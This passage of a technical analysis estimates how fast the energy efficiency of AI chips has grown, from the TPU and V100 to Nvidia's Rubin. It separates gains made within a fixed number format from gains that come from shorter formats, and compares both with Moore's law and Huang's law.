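The speeds and power ratings for the older chips are the makers' published specifications, and Epoch AI's hardware table lists matching 16-bit speeds for the Nvidia models. The B300 speeds are one-eighth of those in Nvidia's table of eight-chip boards, and its power rating comes from the cloud company Verda. The MI355X is AMD's first chip with FP4, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives its dense 4-bit speed as 10,066 trillion operations a second.

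Rubin's figures are the least certain. Nvidia's preliminary data sheet lists dense speeds of 35 quadrillion operations a second at 4 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 4 quadrillion at 16 bits, but no power rating. The table uses the 1,800 watts per chip that Nvidia assumes in its performance projections. AgentWiki, a less reliable source, lists two power settings, about 1,800 and 2,300 watts. At 2,300 watts, Rubin would do 7.6 trillion 8-bit or 15.2 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

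Google's latest TPUs, the 8t and 8i of 2026, are missing from the table because Google has published their speeds but not their rated power. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the 8t does 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. At that speed, it would match the B200's efficiency if it drew 1,400 watts, and Rubin's if it drew about 650. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Google's claim that the new chips have twice the performance per watt of their predecessor, Ironwood. Part of that gain comes from better liquid cooling, which chip-level figures leave out. Ironwood's fastest format is 8-bit, so if Google compared it with the 8t at 4 bits, the shorter format could account for most of the doubling.

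### Growth with the format held fixed

The next table shows growth from several starting chips to Rubin. The number of years is the difference between the two chips' calendar years in the chip table.

| Format | Starting chip | Start → end (trillions per joule) | Total growth | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | V100 (2017) | 0.42 → 2.22 | 5.3-fold | 20% | 3.7 years |
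| 16-bit | T4 (2018) | 0.93 → 2.22 | 2.4-fold | 12% | 6.4 years |
| 16-bit | A100 (2020) | 0.78 → 2.22 | 2.8-fold | 19% | 4.0 years |
| 8-bit | First TPU (2015) | 1.23 → 9.72 | 7.9-fold | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 8-bit | V100 (2017) | 0.21 → 9.72 | 46-fold | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 8-bit | T4 (2018) | 1.86 → 9.72 | 5.2-fold | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 8-bit | A100 (2020) | 1.56 → 9.72 | 6.2-fold | 36% | 2.3 years |
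| 4-bit | T4 (2018) | 3.71 → 19.4 | 5.2-fold | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 4-bit | A100 (2020) | 3.12 → 19.4 | 6.2-fold | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 4-bit | B200 (2024) | 9.00 → 19.4 | 2.2-fold | 47% | 1.8 years |

The V100 is a poor starting point for measuring growth in 8-bit efficiency because its matrix circuits accept only 16-bit inputs. Its 8-bit multiplications run on the chip's ordinary processors at about 63 trillion operations a second, half its 16-bit speed. Most of the 46-fold growth since then comes from adding matrix circuits that accept 8-bit inputs, which is a one-time gain. The first TPU had such circuits two years before the V100, and was about six times as efficient at 8 bits despite a much older manufacturing process.

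The T4 raises the opposite problem. It came out a year after the V100, on the same 12-nanometre process, but did more than twice as many 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia designed it as a small 70-watt card for running trained models, and small, low-power chips tend to do well on this measure. Its data-sheet figure may also be too high. The T4 has 320 matrix circuits that each do 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, so it reaches its listed 16-bit speed of 65 trillion operations a second only at its top clock rate of 1.59 billion cycles a second. It may not be able to hold that rate for long within 70 watts. If it can't, its real efficiency was lower, and growth since 2018 has been faster than the table shows.

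A trend line fitted to all the chips depends less on any single one. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of the 8-bit figures gives growth of 17% a year without the V100 and 24% with it. The same method gives 18% a year for the nine 16-bit figures. These fits are rough because they mix large and small chips from four companies, but they suggest that the long-run trend for a fixed format is around 20% a year.

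The growth was also uneven. From the first TPU to the A100, 8-bit efficiency rose by only 27% in five years, although the process went from 28 to 7 nanometres. The A100 is a much more general chip, with 64-bit arithmetic, fast memory and links to other chips, which all use part of its 400 watts. Growth since the A100 has been much faster, but a large part of it is due to Rubin. The 8-bit growth rate is 21% a year from the A100 to the B300 and 36% a year from the A100 to Rubin, or 30% if Rubin's rated power is 2,300 watts.

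AMD's recent chips show the same slow growth at 8 bits. SemiAnalysis lists the 2023 MI300X at 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. At AMD's rated 750 watts, that is 3.5 trillion operations per joule, compared with 3.6 trillion for the MI355X two years later. The newer chip's main advantage is doing twice as many operations per joule at 4 bits.

### Formats that makers cut or dropped

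The 4-bit series has a gap between 2020 and 2024. Nvidia supported INT4 on the T4 and A100, dropped it from the H100, and brought 4-bit arithmetic back as FP4 on the B200. An H100 can still store a model's numbers in 4 bits, but it has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying. Its peak at 8 bits is 2.83 trillion operations per joule, compared with 3.12 trillion for INT4 on the A100. Moving software that used INT4 from the A100 to the H100 therefore lowered its peak efficiency.

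Nvidia has also cut INT8 speed. A board of eight B200s has a listed INT8 speed of 72 quadrillion operations a second, while the same board with B300s has only 3 quadrillion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* describes this as a trade in which the B300 gained up to 50% in dense FP4 speed but lost INT8 and 64-bit performance. Verda's figure of 0.15 quadrillion dense INT8 operations a second for the B300 gives 0.14 trillion operations per joule, about a ninth of the first TPU's efficiency ten years earlier. Rubin is no better at INT8. An INT8-only series would therefore have to end at the B200, with growth of 15% a year since the first TPU. For later chips, the 8-bit trend is based on FP8 instead.

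The B300 and B200 use the same class of manufacturing process, so their differences in efficiency mostly reflect design choices. The B300's 4-bit efficiency is 36% higher than the B200's, but its 8-bit and 16-bit efficiencies are about 9% lower because it draws more power at the same speed.

Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, whereas earlier chips double their speed each time the format halves in length. That doubling matches the roughly twofold energy saving expected from the circuits. Compared with the B200, Rubin does 2.2 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits and at 4 bits, but slightly fewer at 16 bits. Nvidia seems to have used nearly all the gains from a new manufacturing process to improve short formats.

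Energy efficiency has grown slowly for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a format that designers no longer favour. The V100 did about 0.052 trillion of these operations per joule, the H100 0.096 trillion and Rubin 0.072 trillion, which is average growth of under 4% a year since 2017. Rubin can reach higher 32-bit speeds on matrix multiplication, but only by emulating 32-bit arithmetic on its matrix circuits.

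Dividing by rated power assumes that a chip draws its full power in every format. But a B300 doing INT8 arithmetic at a thirtieth of its FP8 speed almost certainly draws much less than 1,100 watts, and Rubin may not reach 1,800 watts in 16-bit work. The table therefore probably understates both chips' efficiency in the formats they support weakly, and growth in those formats may be somewhat faster than it appears. The assumption is safer for formats with plenty of circuits, such as FP8 and FP4 on Rubin.

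### Growth when the format is allowed to shrink

The lowest-format trend requires a judgement about which formats were in use for AI. The trend here uses 16-bit figures for the V100, 8-bit figures for the first TPU, T4, A100 and H100, and 4-bit figures for the B200 and later chips. The T4 and A100 could do 4-bit arithmetic, but few AI models used it in those years.

| Starting chip and format | Start → Rubin at 4 bits (trillions per joule) | Total growth | Growth a year | Doubling time |
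|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015), 8-bit | 1.23 → 19.4 | 16-fold | 29% | 2.8 years |
| V100 (2017), 16-bit | 0.42 → 19.4 | 47-fold | 53% | 1.6 years |
| T4 (2018), 8-bit | 1.86 → 19.4 | 10-fold | 34% | 2.4 years |
| A100 (2020), 8-bit | 1.56 → 19.4 | 12-fold | 52% | 1.6 years |

Growth is again slowest when measured from chips that were already efficient at 8 bits. The first TPU used a short format two years before the V100 came out with a longer one, so a series that begins with the TPU includes only one halving of format length. Using the T4's 4-bit performance removes the effect of shrinking formats and lowers the rate from that chip to the fixed-format 23%. The V100 and A100 are better starting points for large chips that can also train models, and both give a rate just above 50%. If Rubin's power were 2,300 watts, the rate from the V100 would be 49%.

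Google's figures for its own chips suggest a similar rate. When it launched Ironwood in 2025, Google said the chip was nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first Cloud TPU, a 16-bit design that it announced in 2017 but dated to 2018 in the comparison. Another doubling with the 2026 generation would bring the gain to about 60-fold, or 58% a year from 2017 and 67% a year from 2018. The last doubling includes cooling.

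Still higher figures are possible with an earlier start. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, writes that a single AI chip might become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster in a decade. Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which had no matrix circuits, did about 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. Rubin at 4 bits is about 1,700 times as fast, which falls within Liang's range. But Rubin also draws six times the power, so operations per joule grew about 280-fold, or roughly 75% a year. That growth can be split into three steps:

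| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| P100 to V100 at 16 bits, mostly from adding matrix circuits | 6 |
| V100 to Rubin at 16 bits | 5.3 |
| 16 bits to 4 bits on Rubin | 8.8 |
| Total | 280 |

Only the middle step resembles a steady trend, and it contributes the least to the total. The last step exceeds the fourfold gain expected from halving the bit width twice because Rubin's 16-bit performance is relatively low. On the B200, the same change of format gives exactly a fourfold gain.

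### Epoch AI's estimates

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the growth of energy efficiency several times. Its first large study, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), covered 47 machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023 and 1,948 other graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. The researchers took peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications and fitted a trend to 32-bit operations per second per watt. For the 43 machine-learning chips with enough data, efficiency grew 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. When they refitted the trend on 1,000 random resamplings, 90% of the doubling times fell between 2.7 and 3.3 years. For the other graphics processors, efficiency grew 29% a year, doubling every 2.7 years.

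This trend tracks a single number format and deliberately excludes matrix circuits and shorter formats. The study measured their speed separately, relative to each chip's own 32-bit rate. On average, 16-bit matrix arithmetic was about 8 times as fast, 8-bit about 13 times and 4-bit about 18 times. On the H100, 8-bit was about 30 times as fast. The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest, because 32-bit efficiency has barely improved on Nvidia's large AI chips since then. The most efficient chip in the study, Nvidia's L40, did 0.30 trillion 32-bit operations per joule, about four times as many as Rubin does without emulation.

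A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a faster rate for leading chips, a doubling every two years. In its examples, which use 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion. MTIA's efficiency is already close to Rubin's, so a smaller chip can be years ahead of larger ones, as with the T4.

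Epoch AI's estimate of 40% a year is about twice the 16-bit rate in the tables above, and part of the reason may be the starting date. A series that starts before matrix circuits appeared includes the sixfold jump from the P100 to the V100. Growth at 16 bits is 41% a year from the P100 to Rubin, but 20% a year if the series starts with the V100, one year later. This comparison can only suggest an explanation, because Epoch AI's estimate covers many more chips and ends in 2024.

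Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which does not match it. The documentation for Epoch AI's database of over 180 AI chips does not explain the mismatch. The two numbers may come from different studies, since 2.7 years is also the 2023 result for general graphics processors and 40% is the headline figure from 2024. The overview's example, in which the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, fits the 2.7-year doubling time better. The table gives 2.9 times. A threefold gain over the four years between the chips is 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Growth of 40% a year would have produced nearly a fourfold gain.

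Chip speed has grown faster than efficiency because newer chips draw more power. Alongside its hardware table, Epoch AI estimates that speed in 16-bit arithmetic rises 36% a year. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew 32-fold while rated power grew sixfold, so operations per joule grew 5.3-fold.

### Pitfalls in data-sheet figures

Sparse and dense speeds are easy to confuse because makers and journalists often print them side by side. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit speed for the B200 and B300 on its eight-chip boards, but the comparison in Tom's Hardware makes the speed appear to double, from 4.5 quadrillion operations a second for the B200 to 10 for the B300. The 4.5 is a dense figure, and the 10 matches the sparse speed of the faster version of the B300.

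Halving a sparse figure can also understate a chip's dense speed. Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed of 50 quadrillion operations per second is sparse, and its dense speed is 35 quadrillion, or 70% of that. The B300's dense 4-bit speed is 75% of its sparse speed. Dividing Rubin's advertised speed by 1,800 watts gives 27.8 trillion operations per joule, and comparing that with the V100's dense figure would raise the lowest-format trend from 53% to about 60% a year. Nvidia makes a similar comparison in its Rubin data sheet, where a chart showing a tenfold gain in output per megawatt over the B200 uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense for the B200.

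That chart also measures text output from a particular model, which can improve for many reasons besides more energy-efficient arithmetic. The Blackwell data sheet likewise projects that the B200 will use one-twelfth the energy of the previous generation. The peak figures show only a 3.2-fold gain in operations per joule from the H100 to the B200, even when the H100 runs at 8 bits and the B200 at 4.

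The same silicon can also have several power ratings, as these versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chips show:

| Version | Rated power (watts) | Dense 4-bit speed (quadrillions per second) | Trillions of operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B100 | 700 | 7 | 10.0 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 9 | 9.0 |
| One chip in a GB200 system | 1,200 | 10 | 8.3 |
| GB200 board (two chips and a processor) | 2,700 | 20 | 7.4 |
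| B300 | 1,100 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| One chip in a GB300 system | 1,400 | 15 | 10.7 |

The B100 and GB200 board figures come from the computer maker Exxact. Nvidia gives the GB300 speed as a total for a rack of 72 chips. A chip's speed rises less than its power, as expected if it needs a higher voltage to run faster. One chip in a GB200 system uses 71% more power than a B100 and is 43% faster. Choosing a different version can therefore change a chip's apparent efficiency by about a fifth, which is as much as efficiency grows in a typical year for a fixed format.

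Rated power can also differ from the power a chip draws. Google rated its first TPU at 75 watts but measured about 40 watts under load. At 40 watts, its peak speed would give 2.3 trillion operations per joule, and growth to Rubin would fall from 21% to 14% a year. However, that comparison favors the TPU because it uses measured power for the TPU and assumed power for Rubin. Huawei planned for the Ascend 910 to draw 350 watts but gave its maximum as 310 watts at launch, which raised its calculated efficiency by 13% with no change in speed.

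Whole systems are less efficient than their AI chips alone because other components also use power. The GB200 board in the table includes a general-purpose processor, which lowers its efficiency by 11%. For an entire site, Nvidia says 100 megawatts can support 40,000 Rubin chips. That is 2,500 watts per chip, or 14 trillion dense 4-bit operations per joule, compared with 19.4 trillion for the chip alone. If each chip drew 1,800 watts, the chips would use 72% of the site's power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the usual share in AI data centres as about 40%. Nvidia's figure may therefore assume chips running below their full power rating, an unusually efficient site, or both.

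The choice of dates affects growth rates most over short periods. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022, about six months after Nvidia announced it, but dates the B200 to its announcement in March 2024. Those dates imply that 8-bit efficiency grew 37% a year. Using the announcement date for both chips lengthens the gap to two years and lowers the growth rate to 26% a year.

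## Has this growth outpaced Moore's law?

Operations per joule have grown more slowly than Moore's law when the number format stays the same, and faster when the format gets shorter. From Nvidia's V100 (2017) to its B200 (2024), 16-bit operations per joule doubled about every 2.9 years, compared with every two years under Moore's law. From the V100's 16-bit arithmetic to the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, the doubling time was 1.6 years. The chip industry has also fallen behind Moore's law by some definitions. The number of transistors in a package has nearly kept up, but the number per square millimetre and the energy savings from new manufacturing processes have not.

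### Transistors per package and per square millimetre

In 1965, Moore counted the components on a chip, which was then a single piece of silicon. A modern AI chip is a package that may hold several pieces, called dies. Its transistor count can rise because the transistors get smaller or because the package holds more silicon.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Main dies | Transistors (billions) | Silicon area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² |
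|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 15.3 | 610 | 25 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 21.1 | 815 | 26 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 208 | about 1,600 | about 130 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 | about 1,600 | about 210 |

The figures up to the H100, and the B200's transistor count, are Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia gives 336 billion transistors for Rubin, 60% more than its predecessor (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). The areas of the last two chips are estimates. Each chip has two dies near 858 square millimetres, the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the table assumes 800 square millimetres per die. If the dies are at the limit, the densities are about 7% lower.

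From the V100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per package grew 16-fold in nine years, doubling every 2.3 years. Moore's law would have given 23-fold growth. Transistor density grew about eightfold, doubling every three years. Rubin's density may be somewhat overstated, because Nvidia moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies, and the count of 336 billion transistors may include those circuits.

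The two measures differ most clearly between the H100 and the B200. Transistors per package grew 2.6-fold in two years, faster than Moore's law, but a factor of two came from adding a second die. Transistors per square millimetre rose by only about a third.

Shankar and Reuther found a similar pace across many companies' AI chips. Transistor counts grew about 20-fold in the decade to 2022, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law. That estimate leaves out two very large processors. Growth exceeds the historical trend when the largest products are included, such as the Cerebras CS-2, whose processor takes up most of a silicon wafer. Moore's law therefore arguably still holds if it is defined as transistors per product, but only because the products have become much larger.

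### Energy saved by new manufacturing processes

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI. When TSMC introduces a process, it states how much less power a circuit needs than on an earlier process at the same speed. Its stated reductions are roughly 60% from 16 to 7 nanometres, 30% from 7 to 5, and 25% to 30% for each of the steps from 5 to 3 and from 3 to 2. Taking the higher figure for the last two steps, the power that remains is

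0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.14

A 2-nanometre circuit should therefore do about seven times as much work per joule as a 16-nanometre one. TSMC began volume production at 16 nanometres in 2015 and at 2 nanometres in 2025, so the gain works out to about 21% a year, or a doubling every 3.6 years. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, gives a 32-fold increase over ten years. Under Dennard scaling, with energy per switch halving every 16 months, the efficiency gain would have been about 180-fold.

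That 21% is close to the long-run growth in 8-bit and 16-bit efficiency of around 20% a year. Taken at face value, TSMC's figures could explain nearly all of the fixed-format trend without any improvement in chip design, but they probably overstate the gains in a finished chip. Google's engineers found that the average arithmetic operation took 2.6 times less energy at 7 nanometres than at 45, while TSMC claims about as much for the shorter step from 16 to 7. Memory and wiring improved less than arithmetic in most cases. Chip designers can also give up some of the energy saving to run circuits faster. Rubin's clock, for example, is 25% faster than its predecessor's.

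Shankar and Reuther also estimated that the energy needed to switch a single transistor fell about tenfold between 2012 and 2022, which would mean that efficiency doubled every three years. But their method seems to divide a chip's power by its clock rate and its transistor count, as if every transistor switched in every cycle, although most do not. If designers add transistors that are idle much of the time, such as memory cells, the estimate falls even when the actual energy per switch stays the same.

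Rated power per transistor is a simpler check. It fell threefold in seven years, from 14 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) on the V100 to 4.8 on the B200. It then rose slightly to 5.4 on Rubin, assuming the chip is rated at 1,800 watts, even though Rubin uses a newer process. The faster clock is a likely reason.

### From the V100 to the B200

The V100 does 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a rated power of 300 watts. For the B200, Nvidia lists the combined speed of a board with eight chips, with sparsity included, so the figures need dividing by 16 to give the dense speed of one chip. The board's 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second become 2.25 quadrillion, and its 144 quadrillion 4-bit operations become 9 quadrillion. Each chip draws up to 1,000 watts. In trillions of operations per joule:

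- V100, 16-bit: 125 ÷ 300 = 0.417
- B200, 16-bit: 2,250 ÷ 1,000 = 2.25
- B200, 4-bit: 9,000 ÷ 1,000 = 9.0

From the V100 to the B200, efficiency at 16 bits rose 5.4-fold. Using 4 bits instead of 16 on the B200 multiplies that gain by four, to 21.6-fold.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to say what share of the growth came from each source. Using base 2, the result is a number of doublings:

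log₂ 21.6 = log₂ 5.4 + log₂ 4

4.43 = 2.43 + 2.00

Energy efficiency doubled 4.4 times in seven years, 0.9 more than the 3.5 doublings expected from Moore's law. Shorter formats contributed two of those doublings, or 45% of the growth. Everything else contributed the remaining 55%, so efficiency within a fixed format doubled 2.4 times, 1.1 fewer than expected from Moore's law.

Over the same seven years, the number of transistors per package rose 9.9-fold, or almost as fast as Moore's law, yet efficiency at 16 bits rose only about half as much. The reason is that the extra transistors needed extra power:

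efficiency gain = growth in transistors × growth in speed per transistor ÷ growth in power

5.4 = 9.9 × 1.8 ÷ 3.3

The factor of 1.8 reflects a faster clock and a larger share of the chip devoted to matrix arithmetic. If Nvidia could have added these transistors without raising power, efficiency at 16 bits would have grown 18-fold, easily outpacing Moore's law. Under Dennard scaling, Nvidia could have added them without increasing power or silicon area. But the B200 has about twice the area of the V100 and uses more than three times the power.

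### The same calculation with Rubin

Replacing the B200 with Rubin extends the comparison by two years and changes the result considerably. At 1,800 watts, Rubin does 2.22 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, slightly fewer than the B200, and 19.4 trillion 4-bit operations per joule.

| Measure | V100 to B200 (7 years) | Doubling time | V100 to Rubin (9 years) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
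| Moore's law | 11-fold | 2.0 years | 23-fold | 2.0 years |
| Transistors per package | 9.9-fold | 2.1 years | 16-fold | 2.3 years |
| Transistors per mm² | about 5-fold | 3.0 years | about 8-fold | 3.0 years |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 5.4-fold | 2.9 years | 5.3-fold | 3.7 years |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit to 4-bit | 21.6-fold | 1.6 years | 47-fold | 1.6 years |

The 47-fold gain equals 5.54 doublings, of which 2.41 came from better efficiency at 16 bits and 3.13 from the change of format. The change of format accounts for 56% of the doublings, up from 45% in the earlier comparison, although both comparisons start and end with the same formats.

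Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in 4-bit speed over the fastest version of the B200 to three changes. Nvidia increased the number of processor blocks from 160 to 224, raised the clock rate from 1.90 to 2.38 billion cycles a second, and doubled the width of the matrix circuits in each block. The wider circuits work only at 4 and 8 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin benefits only from the extra blocks and the faster clock, and its listed speed rises 1.6-fold. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that Nvidia expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats.

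Rubin does 8.75 times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, and the shorter numbers alone would normally account for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.2 reflects Nvidia's decision to favor short formats when allocating transistors. If that decision is counted separately, shorter numbers contributed 36% of the growth since the V100, the decision contributed 20%, and improvement within a fixed format contributed 44%.

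The order of the calculation matters too, as the T4 of 2018 shows. This small Nvidia card can do both 16-bit and 4-bit matrix arithmetic, so there are two ways to get from its 16-bit efficiency to Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, a 21-fold gain:

| Order of the steps | Gain from format | Gain at a fixed format | Format's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the format on the T4, then move to Rubin | 4.0 | 5.2 | 46% |
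| Move to Rubin, then shorten the format | 8.75 | 2.4 | 71% |

Both rows are correct. They differ because Nvidia improved 4-bit arithmetic more than 16-bit arithmetic, and the first row counts that extra improvement as fixed-format progress while the second counts it as a format gain. With the V100, only the second order is possible, because its matrix circuits can't multiply 4-bit numbers. The data therefore support only an approximate split, with roughly half the improvement coming from format and half from other gains.

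Rubin's power draw adds further uncertainty. Chu and colleagues report that the 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt versions are the same hardware with different software settings. Nvidia defines the lower setting as the one for best performance per watt and the higher as the one for maximum throughput. If Rubin reaches its advertised speed only at 2,300 watts, the doubling time lengthens to 1.7 years for shrinking formats and to 4.4 years at 16 bits. Neither change would alter the comparison with Moore's law.

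### Dally's thousandfold gain

In his 2023 talk on deep learning hardware, Dally explained how the speed of a single Nvidia chip in AI inference, the running of trained models, had grown a thousandfold in ten years. His chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He divided the gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
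|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

The efficiency gain from complex instructions, such as those that multiply two small matrices, is largely a one-time gain, because control circuits now use so little of the energy that reducing it further would not save much.

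Dally attributes a 16-fold gain to number formats, four times what data sheets would suggest. That figure describes the multiplier circuit better than the whole chip, where each of the two halvings from 32 to 8 bits usually only doubles the speed. If formats contributed only a factor of four, they would account for 20% of the doublings and the other causes for the remaining 80%.

The process factor of 2.5, by contrast, looks low. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times the K20X's 7.1 billion, and Nvidia could not have fitted its large matrix circuits on a 28-nanometre chip. Dally counts those circuits under formats and instructions, though they also needed the new processes. His claim that smaller transistors mattered little is therefore fair if it refers to how much faster each transistor became, but less convincing if it refers to what would have happened without them.

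The factor for sparsity has the weakest support. It requires two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to be zero. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, write that nobody used the feature because it meant removing weights and retraining the model. Chu and colleagues describe its use as minimal and note that AMD dropped it for the short block-scaled formats on the MI355X to save silicon. Without sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain is about 500-fold.

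Rubin uses a different form of sparsity, which removes zeros from intermediate results while the model runs and needs no retraining. Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain in 4-bit speed over the previous generation with this sparsity, but the gain without it is 3.5-fold. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published no data on how the new method affects accuracy.

### From speed per chip to energy

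Dally's thousandfold gain is in speed per chip, but the newer H100 is rated at 700 watts, about three times the K20X's 235 watts. Efficiency therefore rose about 340-fold, or 170-fold without sparsity. The 170-fold gain is still much more than the 32-fold of Moore's law, and corresponds to growth of 67% a year, or a doubling every 1.3 years.

It is a lowest-format figure, however, since it compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 8-bit arithmetic in 2022. How much remains at a fixed format depends on which format factor one accepts:

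| Assumed gain from 32-bit to 8-bit | Remaining growth in efficiency | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold, as in Dally's account | 11-fold | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 4-fold, as on most data sheets | 42-fold | 45% | 1.9 years |

Growth in the second row is slightly faster than Moore's law. But both rows include the one-time gain from matrix instructions, which arrived in the middle of the decade. Growth measured from the V100, which already had these instructions, is well below Moore's law at a fixed format.

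One of Dally's slides lists the H100's efficiency as 9 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, well above even the sparse data-sheet figure of 5.7 trillion. The slide includes no explanation for the higher figure, which would be right if the chip drew about 440 watts at full sparse speed.

The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) summarizes a workshop at which Dally estimated that speed per chip grew 5,000-fold and hardware efficiency 1,250-fold between 2012 and 2024. These figures imply that power rose fourfold, which fits an increase from 235 watts to about 1,000. However, the 5,000-fold gain relies on a sparse speed of 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and the version of Nvidia's chip that reaches it is rated at 1,200 watts. The dense speed and 1,200 watts give an efficiency gain of about 500-fold, or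 68% a year. That is less than half of Dally's estimate but still eight times the 64-fold gain that Moore's law gives over twelve years.

### Huang's law

Some people call this rapid growth Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* first used the name, and a *Wall Street Journal* column later made it popular. The article applies the name to the thousandfold gain in Dally's chart, which means speed per chip doubled every year.

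Moore's law and Huang's law therefore describe different quantities. Merritt contrasts them by describing Moore's law as a doubling of performance every two years, but Moore's forecasts were about the number of components on a chip. Nvidia has raised speed per chip by using more power, more silicon and numbers with fewer bits. The part of the gain that comes from higher power does not reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of computation.

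Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* raises the different objection that the gains depend mainly on human ingenuity, which seems too unpredictable to be the basis of a law. With Dennard scaling, engineers had a method to follow, but no method predicts when someone will find the next improvement like the matrix instruction.

But Moore's law also relied on ingenuity from the start. In Moore's 1975 breakdown of the growth so far, better circuit and device design was the largest factor, and he lowered his forecast because he thought such improvements were nearly used up. The law lasted for decades more because finer lines continued to provide gains.

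Dally now views his own factors much as Moore viewed his. In 2023 he was confident that Huang's law would continue, according to Merritt. At the 2024 workshop he said that number formats and complex instructions, which make up 77% of the doublings in his breakdown, were "largely mined out", and that he did not expect much from smaller transistors either. Huang's law is better understood as describing one decade in which several large gains happened to coincide, and it gives little reason to expect a thousandfold gain in the next.

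### Is a shorter format an efficiency gain or a change of unit?

The lowest-format trend counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. A critic can object that this treats making operations smaller as a gain in efficiency. A 4-bit operation handles less information and needs a much smaller circuit, so we should expect hardware to perform more of them per joule.

One way to test this objection is to count bits instead of operations, by multiplying operations per joule by the length of the numbers. The V100 at 16 bits processes 0.417 × 16 = 6.7 trillion bits per joule. The B200 processes 36 trillion at 16, 8 or 4 bits, because its speed doubles each time the length halves. The gain from the V100 to the B200 is therefore 5.4-fold, whichever format the B200 uses. For Rubin at 4 bits, the gain is 12-fold over nine years, or a doubling every 2.5 years, which is still slower than Moore's law.

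A stricter measure would count the one-bit products inside each multiplication. An FP16 multiplication has 121 of them, and an FP4 multiplication has 4. By this count, the B200 at 4 bits does about 30% less work per joule than the V100 did at 16 bits. Depending on the unit of work, then, efficiency from the V100 to the B200 rose 22-fold, rose 5-fold or fell.

The counterargument is that customers buy AI chips to produce text, images or trained models rather than to process bits. If a model does equally well with 4-bit numbers, each answer takes less energy, because the longer format was using energy on digits that made no difference. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* reports that leading open models now come in 4-bit versions with almost the same accuracy as at 8 bits and nearly twice the throughput per chip.

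Shorter formats also took engineering work. Rounding a model's numbers to the nearest 4-bit value is easy, but keeping the model accurate required block scaling, new training methods and circuits to support them. Excluding these advances because they changed the unit would leave out some of the most valuable work on AI chips in the past decade.

New hardware is making the unit harder to define. Ibarra and colleagues describe a mode on Rubin in which the chip stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, or 3.125 bits per weight including the table. The chip looks up the value and then multiplies it as an 8-bit number. This saves energy on moving the weights from memory, but counting the multiplication as a 3-bit operation would exaggerate the efficiency of the arithmetic.

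The objection to mixing formats is persuasive for a comparison with Moore's law. Moore's law describes progress in making chips, and a fixed-format trend is the closest equivalent for energy because it excludes the switch to shorter formats, which depends on what AI models can tolerate. The lowest-format trend is more relevant for estimating how much electricity AI will need, provided that models use the short format for most of their arithmetic. If half of a model's operations need 16 bits and the rest use 4, for example, the B200 averages only 3.6 trillion operations per joule, much closer to its 16-bit figure of 2.25 trillion than to its 4-bit figure of 9 trillion.

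## Are 8-bit and 4-bit operations as useful as longer ones?

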